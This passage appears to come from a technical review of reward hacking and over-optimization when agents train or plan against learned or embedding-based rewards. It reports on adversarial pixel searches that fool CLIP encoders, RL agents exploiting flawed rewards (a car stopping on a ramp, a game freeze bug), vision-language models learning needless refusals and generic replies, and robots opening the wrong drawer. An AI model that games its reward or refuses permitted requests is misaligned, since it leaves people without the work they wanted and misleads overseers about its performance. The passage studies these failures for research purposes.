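The similarity tests above used images that nobody had altered to fool a network. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests encoders on images that have been altered this way. In its main test, NIGHTS, the encoder has to pick which of two images people consider closer to a reference image. A search algorithm alters the reference image to make the encoder pick the wrong one. The algorithm may change each color value of each pixel by at most 4 steps on a 0 to 255 scale, which is usually too little for people to notice.

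The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the search. FARE and TeCoA are two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, which trains an encoder on altered images so it learns to resist them.

| Encoder | Ordinary CLIP, before | Ordinary CLIP, after | FARE, before | FARE, after | TeCoA, before | TeCoA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 71.8 | 91.0 | 79.1 |
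| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 71.5 | 91.9 | 79.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 74.3 | 92.3 | 81.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 87.2 | 65.4 | 89.1 | 74.9 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0% means the search found a wrong answer for almost every reference image. DINO, the predecessor of the encoder in Zhou and colleagues' robot planner, fell from 90.2% to 1.1%. Every model did worse on a second dataset, BAPPS, which uses small image patches. Ordinary CLIP again fell to almost zero, and the fine-tuned versions kept only 14% to 29%.

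ViT-L/14 did worst both before and after fine-tuning, though it has about 430 million parameters and the two smaller ViT models have about 150 million. Its original training data also differed, so this doesn't show that size makes encoders more fragile. The zeros could also hide an advantage for larger models that would appear if the search were limited to smaller changes. Still, they show that an encoder can be about 85% accurate on ordinary images even when a very small change to nearly any of them causes an error.

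In another experiment, Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and used a search to change its pixels to maximize the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a target photograph. This is the same objective as a reward based on a goal image, except that the optimizer controls every pixel. The search produced noise that looked nothing like the target when it used ordinary CLIP, but a recognizable picture of the right content when it used the FARE version. So adversarial fine-tuning changed what the optimizer found as well as the encoder's test scores.

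### How adversarial fine-tuning works and what it costs

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE. It starts from an ordinary CLIP image encoder $f_0$ and trains a copy $f$ to minimize

$$\max_{z\in B(x)}\|f(z)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of images that differ from the training image $x$ by no more than a fixed amount in any color value. Training searches this set for the image $z$ whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of $x$, then adjusts the copy's weights to move the embedding of $z$ closer to that original embedding. This takes two passes over ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

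FARE needs no labels and leaves the text encoder alone, so a designer can keep using the same goal sentences. The rewards will shift a little. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that an image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most

$$\frac{2\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|}{\|f_0(x)\|}$$

For example, if an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1. That may still be enough to change the ranking of states with similar scores.

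Fine-tuning an encoder to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by an amount that depends on the task. Schlarmann and colleagues put their fine-tuned encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. On one set of questions, LLaVA's score on ordinary images fell from 74.5 to 71.7 with an encoder trained on changes of up to 2 steps per color value, and to 68.3 with one trained on changes of up to 4. Its score under attack rose from 0 to 23.0 and 30.5, respectively. Fine-tuned encoders also lost accuracy at classifying images by their captions, so a designer who uses one for text goals should expect somewhat less accurate rewards on ordinary states.

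On NIGHTS, by contrast, the fine-tuned models were 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that tiny changes can disturb, and so favors features that people use, such as shape. If they are right, adversarial training could make an encoder for goal images both harder to fool and closer to human judgment without making it larger.

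Croce and colleagues report, however, that sufficiently large changes still defeat the fine-tuned encoders completely. The FARE version of ViT-L/14 was also less accurate when the search had to keep the total change small (52.2%) than when it had to keep the change to each color value small (65.4%).

### Visible changes and model size

Size helps more clearly when the changes to an image are visible and not tailored to the network. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images with shifted colors, overlaid geometric patterns, or blur and other corruptions, and on artistic renderings of familiar objects. They measured the failure rate, the percentage of images that a model classified correctly before the change and incorrectly afterwards.

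A model with ten times as much training data had a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower on average, and one with ten times as many parameters had a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, so each figure includes some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

$$\text{failure rate}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

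With model size held fixed, ten times as much data now lowers the failure rate by less than half a percentage point. This estimate probably understates the value of more data, because the models' data also differs in quality. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

Data quality seems to matter a lot. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. The best SigLIP models, which learn from image-caption pairs as CLIP does, nearly matched it, but they trained on about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they trained on, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that noisy captions and images from the web caused this. Within the DINOv2 family, though, larger models were consistently more robust.

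People still did better than any of the models. Six participants classified more than 93% of images correctly even under the strongest geometric pattern, while the best models classified about 87% of such images correctly.

Size can help so much here, even though every ordinary CLIP model fell to zero on NIGHTS, because none of these changes came from a search that used the network's own scores. Zimmerli and colleagues in effect sampled errors, while Croce and colleagues used the score to search for them. As in the earlier example with 20 yes-or-no features, making errors rarer helps much more against sampling than against such a search.

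Scale may also help against directed search when combined with adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues describe earlier experiments on small images in which accuracy under attack rose with model and dataset size, then leveled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too.

### Can an agent reach the images that fool an encoder?

The main objection to using these results against embedding-based objectives is that an agent can't set pixels directly. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 color values, and the search in the NIGHTS test could adjust all of them independently. A robot arm with seven joints controls seven angles and the positions of the objects it can move. Almost none of the precise patterns that fool CLIP correspond to any arrangement of the arm and the objects around it. On a real robot, camera noise and small changes in lighting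 would also disturb such a pattern. Pixel attacks therefore show that an encoder has errors close to ordinary images, but not that an agent can reach them.

This objection is strong for robots with a narrow range of movement. The visible changes that Zimmerli and colleagues tested are also closer to what a robot could cause, for example by covering part of an object or casting a shadow, and larger models were more robust to them. That fits with the CLIP humanoid results, where apparent reward hacking disappeared with larger models.

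But the pixel search had to keep each image almost unchanged, while an agent can rearrange the entire scene if that raises its score. Adversarial fine-tuning gives no guarantee against changes that large. In a simulator without noise, the agent may also be able to return to the same high-scoring bad state every time.

How much of the image an agent controls also depends on its environment. An agent that operates a phone or computer could use a drawing program or a folder of pictures to control what most of the screen shows. For such an agent, the pixel results are much closer to a realistic test. Agents that plan with a world model have another weakness, because a sequence of actions can itself be an adversarial input to the model.

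A fairer test for robots would search over joint angles and object positions in a simulator, score the rendered images with encoders of several sizes, and have people judge the highest-scoring scenes. The 2023 humanoid study did part of this, but only for one pose and the states one agent had visited. If people kept approving of the top scenes as the search grew, and approved more often with larger encoders, that would be much better evidence that scale helps than accuracy on photographs is.

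## What happens in experiments when the agent or the reward model grows?

Larger reward models could usually be optimized further before the true reward fell. Some larger agents exploited flaws that smaller agents missed, while others started out more competent and exploited the reward less. Most of this evidence comes from language models and hand-written rewards, and no published study appears to vary encoder size and agent strength together.

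Growth in the agent and growth in the reward model are easy to confuse because researchers often produce both by enlarging a neural network. A larger reward model gives different scores, while a larger agent may be better at finding ways to raise its score. An agent can also become stronger without more parameters, through longer training, finer control or better sensors.

### A large model in place of people

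Finding the point where the true reward starts to fall takes many human judgments, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

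The team used best-of-N with up to 60,000 answers per question, and also reinforcement learning. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much optimization helps at first and $\beta$ measures how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and loses its gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for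 up to 60,000 well.

Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller $\beta$.

In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-N reaches its highest gold score, 1, at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.2 and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the highest gold score is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. The agent can then search about nine times as many answers before the gold score starts to fall, and the peak score is 25% higher. But there is still a peak as long as $\beta$ is above zero, and an agent that searches far enough will pass it.

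Larger reward models may be more robust only because they are more accurate. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, even if they differed in size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

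The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy scored "a sponge" highest among 10 answers, "a tornado" highest among 100, and "a pothole" highest among 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, which is the correct answer. The curves measure only how far the agent departs from the gold model's preferences, so they miss any further gap between those preferences and what people want.

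### How slowly the safe budget grows with data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far an agent should optimize a reward model trained on a given number of human comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. The designer has $M$ comparisons, and the agent may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

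$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. The term in $K$ arises because an agent that stays close to an uninformed policy can't concentrate much on good responses. The other term arises because the data cover a limited number of responses. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and the data carry no information about the rest. Even an agent that always picked the best of those $2pM$ would gain at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$, because the maximum of many normal draws grows slowly with the number of draws.

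Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can reach this rate of growth, up to a constant factor. They recommend setting $K$ close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimizing the proxy. The table shows this calculation for $p = 0.01$, an invented value.

| Comparisons | Recommended KL budget | Most the agent can gain at that budget | Equivalent best-of-N |
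|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 3.0σ | 270 |
| 1 million | 9.2 | 4.3σ | 27,000 |
| 100 million | 13.8 | 5.3σ | 2.7 million |

Each hundredfold increase in data adds only 4.6 to the budget. For an agent that searches at random, the number of samples that the data can support still grows in proportion to the data, because the KL divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of $N$. An agent that tries a hundred times as many responses therefore needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Reinforcement learning can use up the same budget with far fewer samples.

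To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 answers. The predicted curve, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when noise had flipped a third of them. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the two curves could not be distinguished. It is safer to conclude that the attainable gain grows very slowly with data, and much more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$, which fitted far worse.

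The bound assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, as does the first theorem of Marklund and colleagues. In this model only $p$ allows for generalization, and nobody knows its value for a real task.

### Stronger agents, same reward

The experiments so far improved the reward model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead kept each reward fixed and varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

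The larger agents generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward than smaller agents. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a visible change in behavior.

One of the sudden falls happened on a highway with an on-ramp. As in the earlier traffic example, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never slowed down.

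The average speed can rise if the merging car stops. Suppose there are 20 cars, which all drive at 25 meters per second if the car merges. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 30, and the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its trip. A designer would have had no warning of this from the small networks' behavior, because those networks had not found the strategy.

In one version of Riverraid, more capable agents did better on both the proxy and the true reward. Pan and colleagues used a proxy that rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, so they survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, even though they shot less. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive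 without doing anything.

Kinds of strength other than size also mattered. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its true reward fell while its proxy reward stayed about the same, so watching only the proxy would not have revealed the drop. In another version of Riverraid, longer training helped at first but later did harm.

Most of the flawed rewards had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even over the states that the trained agents visited. EPIC distance is based on this correlation, so a good EPIC score would not have ruled out these failures. The correlation was usually lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, as one would expect if optimization leads agents to the states where the two rewards disagree.

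How bad these failures are depends partly on which reward is treated as the true one. In the insulin case, the larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, as intended. The result counts as a failure only because the true reward was the total cost of treatment, and the larger networks used more insulin. The highway failure doesn't depend on such a choice, since hardly anyone would want a car to wait on the ramp forever.

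### Why larger pretrained models sometimes hack less

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous requests. The rewards were fixed rules, so only the agent grew.

The simplest rule scored only whether the model refused. It gave 3 points for refusing a dangerous request and −3 for answering it, and −1.5 for refusing a harmless request and 1.5 for answering it. With the mix of questions used in training, a model that refused everything would average about 0.12 points from this part of the reward, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. The rule also gave good and useless answers the same score. A second rule added points for using words from a reference answer.

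A much larger model from the same family then checked each response for reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply that ignored the image.

| Size of the trained model | Hacking, refusal rule | Hacking, rule with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Hacking clearly fell as models grew, but it did not stop. With the refusal rule, almost all of the improvement came before 8 billion parameters. Going from 8 billion to 32 billion changed the result by less than three of the 320 test questions. Even at 32 billion, training on the refusal rule made the model's responses worse on 54.9% of the questions, compared with 26.4% for the better rule. The 2-billion model trained on the better rule hacked more than the 32-billion model trained on the refusal rule, so neither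 a good reward nor a large model made up for the lack of the other.

Scale did not always help, either. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave models a large reward for answering any question with one exact refusal sentence. Training with the RLOO algorithm worsened responses to 79.5% of harmless questions for the 2-billion-parameter model and 86.1% for the 8-billion one. With the DAPO algorithm, the share fell from 78.2% for the smaller model to 73.9% for the larger.

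These results seem to contradict the highway case, but the agents grew in different ways. The highway networks had to learn their whole strategy from the reward, so a larger network could discover strategies a smaller one could not. A pretrained model already has many of the skills it needs. A larger one starts out with better behavior and has less to gain from a shortcut.

Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger one to over-optimize sooner. The larger policy also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps. They suggest that a larger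 policy may just be better at imitating the human examples it learned from, without optimizing the reward any harder.

These studies show that a larger pretrained model can be safer under the same training, but they provide little evidence about a larger model that also searches harder. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and they caution that their curves may no longer hold once an agent can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their 2022 models could not do.

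### Robots trained on frozen visual rewards

The experiments closest to an embedding-based objective train robots on scores from frozen vision models. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Robometer, the 4-billion-parameter reward model described earlier, to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator recorded which drawer moved, while the reward model could only infer this from camera images.

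In simulation, training on Robometer's scores raised the robot's success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the rate at which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead, from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's own measure of success raised the success rate at least as much and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same. RoboReward, which has 8 billion parameters, caused the same problem as Robometer. On a real arm, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training on Robometer's scores, and 10% after training on true success.

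Beforehand, Robometer could barely distinguish successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Its scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts. It had looked accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but in most failures the arm had opened no drawer at all, which made them easy to recognize.

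Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula that appeared earlier in Goldilocks' Law. Under optimization pressure $\lambda$, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its score. Under light pressure, any outcome that scores above average becomes more common, even if it scores lower than success. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it replaces attempts in which nothing happens.

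The table shows this formula applied to two policies from the paper, assuming that every attempt gets the average score for its outcome. Robometer scored the first policy's successes slightly above its wrong-drawer attempts. The second policy came from a different drawer layout and had earlier training on learned rewards. Robometer scored its wrong-drawer attempts higher than its successes, 0.70 to 0.63.

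| Pressure λ | First policy: success | First policy: wrong drawer | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Under light pressure, success and failure rise together in both cases, so a designer who stopped at $\lambda = 2$ would see a rising success rate either way and could not tell which kind of reward model they had. Under heavy pressure, a small difference in the ranking determines which outcome dominates. Real scores vary within each outcome, so the result under heavy pressure depends on which outcome has the highest individual scores, not on the averages. Even so, the first row of results under pressure is close to what happened to the first policy in training.

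Failure under heavy optimization pressure also occurred in a more restricted set-up, where the agent could only choose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into a frozen policy. When one training method concentrated on the sequences with the highest Robometer scores, the agent mostly went to the wrong drawers, and the success rate fell in both runs.

This restricted set-up also included a true embedding-based objective. The reward was the cosine similarity between the last camera image and the instruction, as embedded by LIV, a model for images and text. Across the drawer task and a second task, stacking cubes, 11 of 20 training runs made wrong-object failures more common, including runs on both LIV and Robometer. The agent had only 24 options to search, so a common mistake that the encoder scored as progress was enough to cause this harm, without a strong optimizer or an exotic adversarial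 image.

### A reward that rose while the task was never done

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. A simulated robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters processed the video so far and output whether the task was complete, and the robot received a reward for each yes. The robot collected more and more reward during training, but it never completed the task in any of five runs.

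The reward was poor from the start, although the result looks like an optimizer defeating a good one. On short clips from expert demonstrations, the model classified 5.3% of the clips with an unfinished task as successes, but only 0.6% of those with a finished task. It was therefore almost nine times as likely to reward an unfinished task as a finished one. An evaluator who looked only at the unfinished clips would have seen 95% accuracy. The case shows how completely an agent can follow a bad reward, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the reward is accurate.

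A larger reward model did not solve the problem. On two other tasks, pushing a mug under a coffee machine and closing a box, Gumbsch and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The robots trained with the larger model did no better, or did worse. RoboReward, which had worked well in its creators' tests, also failed to produce a useful policy. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that its training on videos of real robots did not carry over to the simulator.

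They also tried RoboCLIP, which rewards the agent for making a video whose embedding is similar to a demonstration's. It led to no meaningful success on any of the four tasks in that comparison. Its raw similarity scores differed by a factor of up to a thousand between successful videos of the same task, so the team had to rescale them before training. The tasks were hard for every method, and even with the true reward the robots succeeded at best 60% to 80% of the time.

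### How far the results carry over to embeddings

The fitted curves for reward-model size come from language models, and they probably overstate how much a larger frozen encoder would help. Every proxy in those experiments learned from labels for the thing it was supposed to measure, so a larger one could get closer to the true reward. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so a larger CLIP model would have smaller errors as a reward only to the extent that matching captions overlaps with measuring the true reward. A designer also can't count CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs as comparisons in the formula from Aouad and colleagues, because a caption doesn't indicate which of two outcomes somebody prefers.

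The language experiments also had an easier starting point. The reward models had been trained on answers from the policy that was about to be optimized, so the first answers they scored resembled their training data. For an encoder trained on internet photographs, images from a robot simulator may differ from the training data from the first step. A robot arm's limited reach rules out some errors, but the drawer experiment shows that the remaining errors can be enough to cause failure.

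The general pattern of improvement followed by decline seems more likely to carry over than the numbers, since it appears with best-of-N, with reinforcement learning and even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, so that one network is both the policy and an implied reward model. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. A model with 1 billion parameters began to over-optimize almost at once. One with 6.9 billion was less prone to it and showed little or no decline with one of the three training methods.

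In that study, the agent and the reward model were the same network, so they grew together and their effects can't be separated. The experiment by Gao and colleagues comes closest to separating them. It compared two policy sizes, first with a reward model of 12 million parameters and then with one of 3 billion, and the results were similar. But it tested only these four combinations, all on language tasks, and the two policies did not differ much in how strongly they optimized against the reward model.

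No one seems to have run even this small grid of experiments for embeddings. The two CLIP studies from 2023 varied the encoder but not the strength of the agent. Luo and colleagues varied the amount of optimization and found that wrong-drawer failures under Robometer kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point, but they did not compare different sizes of the same encoder.

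A study that varied both the agent and the encoder could measure, for each encoder size, how much optimization the agent can apply before the true reward peaks. This would show whether encoders are improving faster than search. The answer could differ between an agent that learns by trial and error and a planner that searches through predicted embeddings, because they explore differently.

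## What happens when a world-model agent plans against a frozen embedding?

A world-model agent that plans against a frozen embedding can reliably reach nearby goals in simple simulated tasks. It often fails when the goal is far away, and in some tasks a longer search makes its plans worse. Researchers have traced many of these failures to the world model's predictions or to the distance of the goal, and a larger encoder does not directly fix either.

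### The planning loop

Zhou and colleagues' DINO-WM starts from an image of the current view and an image of the goal. The frozen DINOv2 encoder divides each image into 196 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers, so an embedding has 75,264 numbers. The planner looks for actions that lead from the current embedding to the goal embedding. It uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), the sampling search described earlier, as does the robot in *V-JEPA 2*. In each round, CEM draws a few hundred action sequences from a normal distribution, then sets the distribution's mean and spread to match the sequences with the lowest cost. The world model's predictor works out where a sequence leads one action at a time, feeding each predicted embedding back in with the next action.

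Suppose an action is a single number that moves a robot along a line from 0, and the goal is at 6. The planner tries −5, −1, 2 and 5, whose squared distances from the goal are 121, 49, 16 and 1. It keeps 2 and 5, so the next samples center on 3.5. After a few more rounds, most samples are close to 6.

Only the last predicted embedding counts toward the objective, so a plan that knocks something over on the way scores as well as a careful one unless the damage is visible at the end.

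Replanning from new images corrects many mistakes. In the Wall task, where a dot must pass through a door into the next room, DINO-WM solved 74% of problems when it carried out a single plan to the end and 96% when it replanned.

The predictor learns from recorded episodes. Leaving out the few earlier frames that it also receives, its training minimizes

$$\|p(z_t, a_t) - \text{enc}(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

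where $z_t$ is the current embedding, $a_t$ the action and $\text{enc}(o_{t+1})$ the embedding of the next image. The encoder supplies both the input and the target, so anyone who replaces the encoder has to train a new predictor. Every comparison of encoders in this setting is therefore really a comparison of encoder-predictor pairs. The predictor's training data can also matter a great deal. On Push-T, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into place, DINO-WM's success rose from 8% with 200 recorded episodes to 92% with 18,500, with the same encoder throughout.

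### Telling the causes of failure apart

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the cost of an action sequence $a$ as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

To find $c_{\text{real}}$, they carry out the actions in the simulator, encode the resulting image, and measure its distance to the goal. The remainder $\epsilon$ is the prediction error. If $c_{\text{real}}$ ranks a bad outcome above a good one, the embedding distance is at fault, and a better encoder might help. If $c_{\text{real}}$ ranks the outcomes correctly and $c$ doesn't, the predictor is at fault.

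This equation does not cover two causes. The planner may never try a good plan, or the goal may be too far away for any plan of the allowed length to reach. In the second case, the plan that ends closest to the goal may not be the one that makes the most progress.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove a bound that separates the encoder's contribution from the predictor's. Suppose the planner picks the cheapest of $M$ fixed plans. Each plan leads to a true state, such as the position and angle of a block, which lies at some squared distance from the goal state. The squared distance for the chosen plan exceeds that of the best plan by at most

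$$2 s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)} \;+\; \frac{2 s_q}{s_z}\left(2 C\delta + \delta^2\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, across the $M$ plans, between squared embedding distance and squared true distance to the goal, both measured on real outcomes. The largest prediction error is $\delta$, and $C$ is the largest embedding distance between a real outcome and the goal. The standard deviations of the squared true and embedding distances are $s_q$ and $s_z$. The first term is zero if the two squared distances are perfectly correlated, and the second is zero if the predictions are exact.

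The bound is loose. With 300 plans and a correlation of 0.99, the first term alone allows an excess of about 3.5 standard deviations. The bound also grows with the number of plans, because a few outcomes can be badly scored even when the correlation is high, as in the earlier fooling-state examples.

### Do larger encoders lead to better plans?

*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its predictor is built on a language model and reads actions as text, such as "move 2 left and 4 up". The team trained a separate predictor for each of three frozen encoders: DINOv2-S (roughly 20 million parameters), DINOv3-L (about 300 million) and SigLIP2 (about 400 million). They trained a fourth for two of the encoders combined.

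The table gives success rates in percent, except for DROID, a set of real-robot recordings, where a score from 0 to 80 measures how closely the planned hand movement matches the recorded one.

| Benchmark | Test cases | DINOv2-S | DINOv3-L | SigLIP2 | DINOv2-S + DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 96 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 60.4 | 96.9 |
| PointMaze | 96 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 37.5 | 59.4 |
| Push-T | 96 | 81.2 | 52.1 | 66.7 | 80.2 |
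| MetaWorld, reach | 48 | 8.3 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 77.1 |
| MetaWorld, reach past a wall | 48 | 4.2 | 52.1 | 8.3 | 54.2 |
| Rope | 24 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Granular | 12 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 41.7 | 66.7 |
| RoboCasa, reach | 32 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 43.8 |
| RoboCasa, place | 32 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| DROID | 64 | 40.2 | 30.3 | 35.5 | 41.5 |
| Average | | 47.7 | 53.7 | 37.3 | 63.0 |

DINOv2-S and DINOv3-L each beat the other on five benchmarks. DINOv3-L has the higher average only because of its large lead on the two MetaWorld tasks. Without them, DINOv2-S would lead 58.0 to 51.2. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as the difference of one test case on Granular, but those on Push-T and MetaWorld are too large to be chance. Song and colleagues tested an older world model with the same two encoders and found a similar split, with the small encoder ahead on Push-T and the large one far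 ahead on MetaWorld.

SigLIP2 is the largest of the three encoders and has the lowest average. Like CLIP, it learned from image-caption pairs, so its result suggests that CLIP-like encoders may work poorly for planning. But the three encoders also differ in training method, data and patch size, so we can't isolate the effect of size from this table. We also can't tell whether DINOv3-L did well on MetaWorld because its distances were better or because its embeddings were easier to predict.

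The choice of encoder output can matter more to a planner than the encoder's size. DINOv2 outputs a vector for each image patch and a summary vector for the whole image. Zhou and colleagues solved 90% of Push-T problems with the patch vectors and 44% with the summary vector from the same network. They suggest that a single vector loses spatial detail. Both kinds of vector worked about equally well in an easy maze.

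A larger embedding also increases the compute needed to evaluate each candidate plan. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train a small encoder and a predictor together from scratch, with 15 million parameters in all. Their model represents an image with about 200 times fewer vectors than DINO-WM and plans up to 48 times faster. With the same amount of compute for planning, it clearly outperformed DINO-WM on Push-T and on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

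Much of the current scaling work enlarges the predictor rather than the encoder. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same planning loop on robots, establishes scaling laws for robot world models, and includes a predictor with 8 billion parameters. A larger predictor can reduce $\epsilon$, but it doesn't change $c_{\text{real}}$ if the encoder stays the same.

### Distant goals defeat even a perfect predictor

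A larger encoder or predictor helps little when the goal lies far beyond the end of the plan. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far ahead a world model gives useful guidance on simulated robot-arm tasks. At moments in expert demonstrations, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. They used the world model to predict the embeddings each option would produce, then scored the option by how close its nearest embedding came to that of an image from later in the demonstration. They counted the guidance as reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the random alternatives scored better than the expert.

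The five frozen encoders tested were similar in size but trained in different ways. Guidance was reliable for targets up to five or ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder, but experts took 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not make guidance reliable for more distant targets.

They then replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly, and replaced embedding distance with the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. The planner still looked only five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned world model with its frozen encoder reached 40% at twenty steps, so exact predictions and positions added only one percentage point at that distance in this set-up.

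A short plan can't reach a distant goal, and ending closer to the goal isn't always progress. Suppose a cup stands behind a box. The hand has to move around the box, and the first few steps may take it further from the cup. A planner that looks only five steps ahead will push the hand against the box, because that is as close to the cup as the hand can get in five steps.

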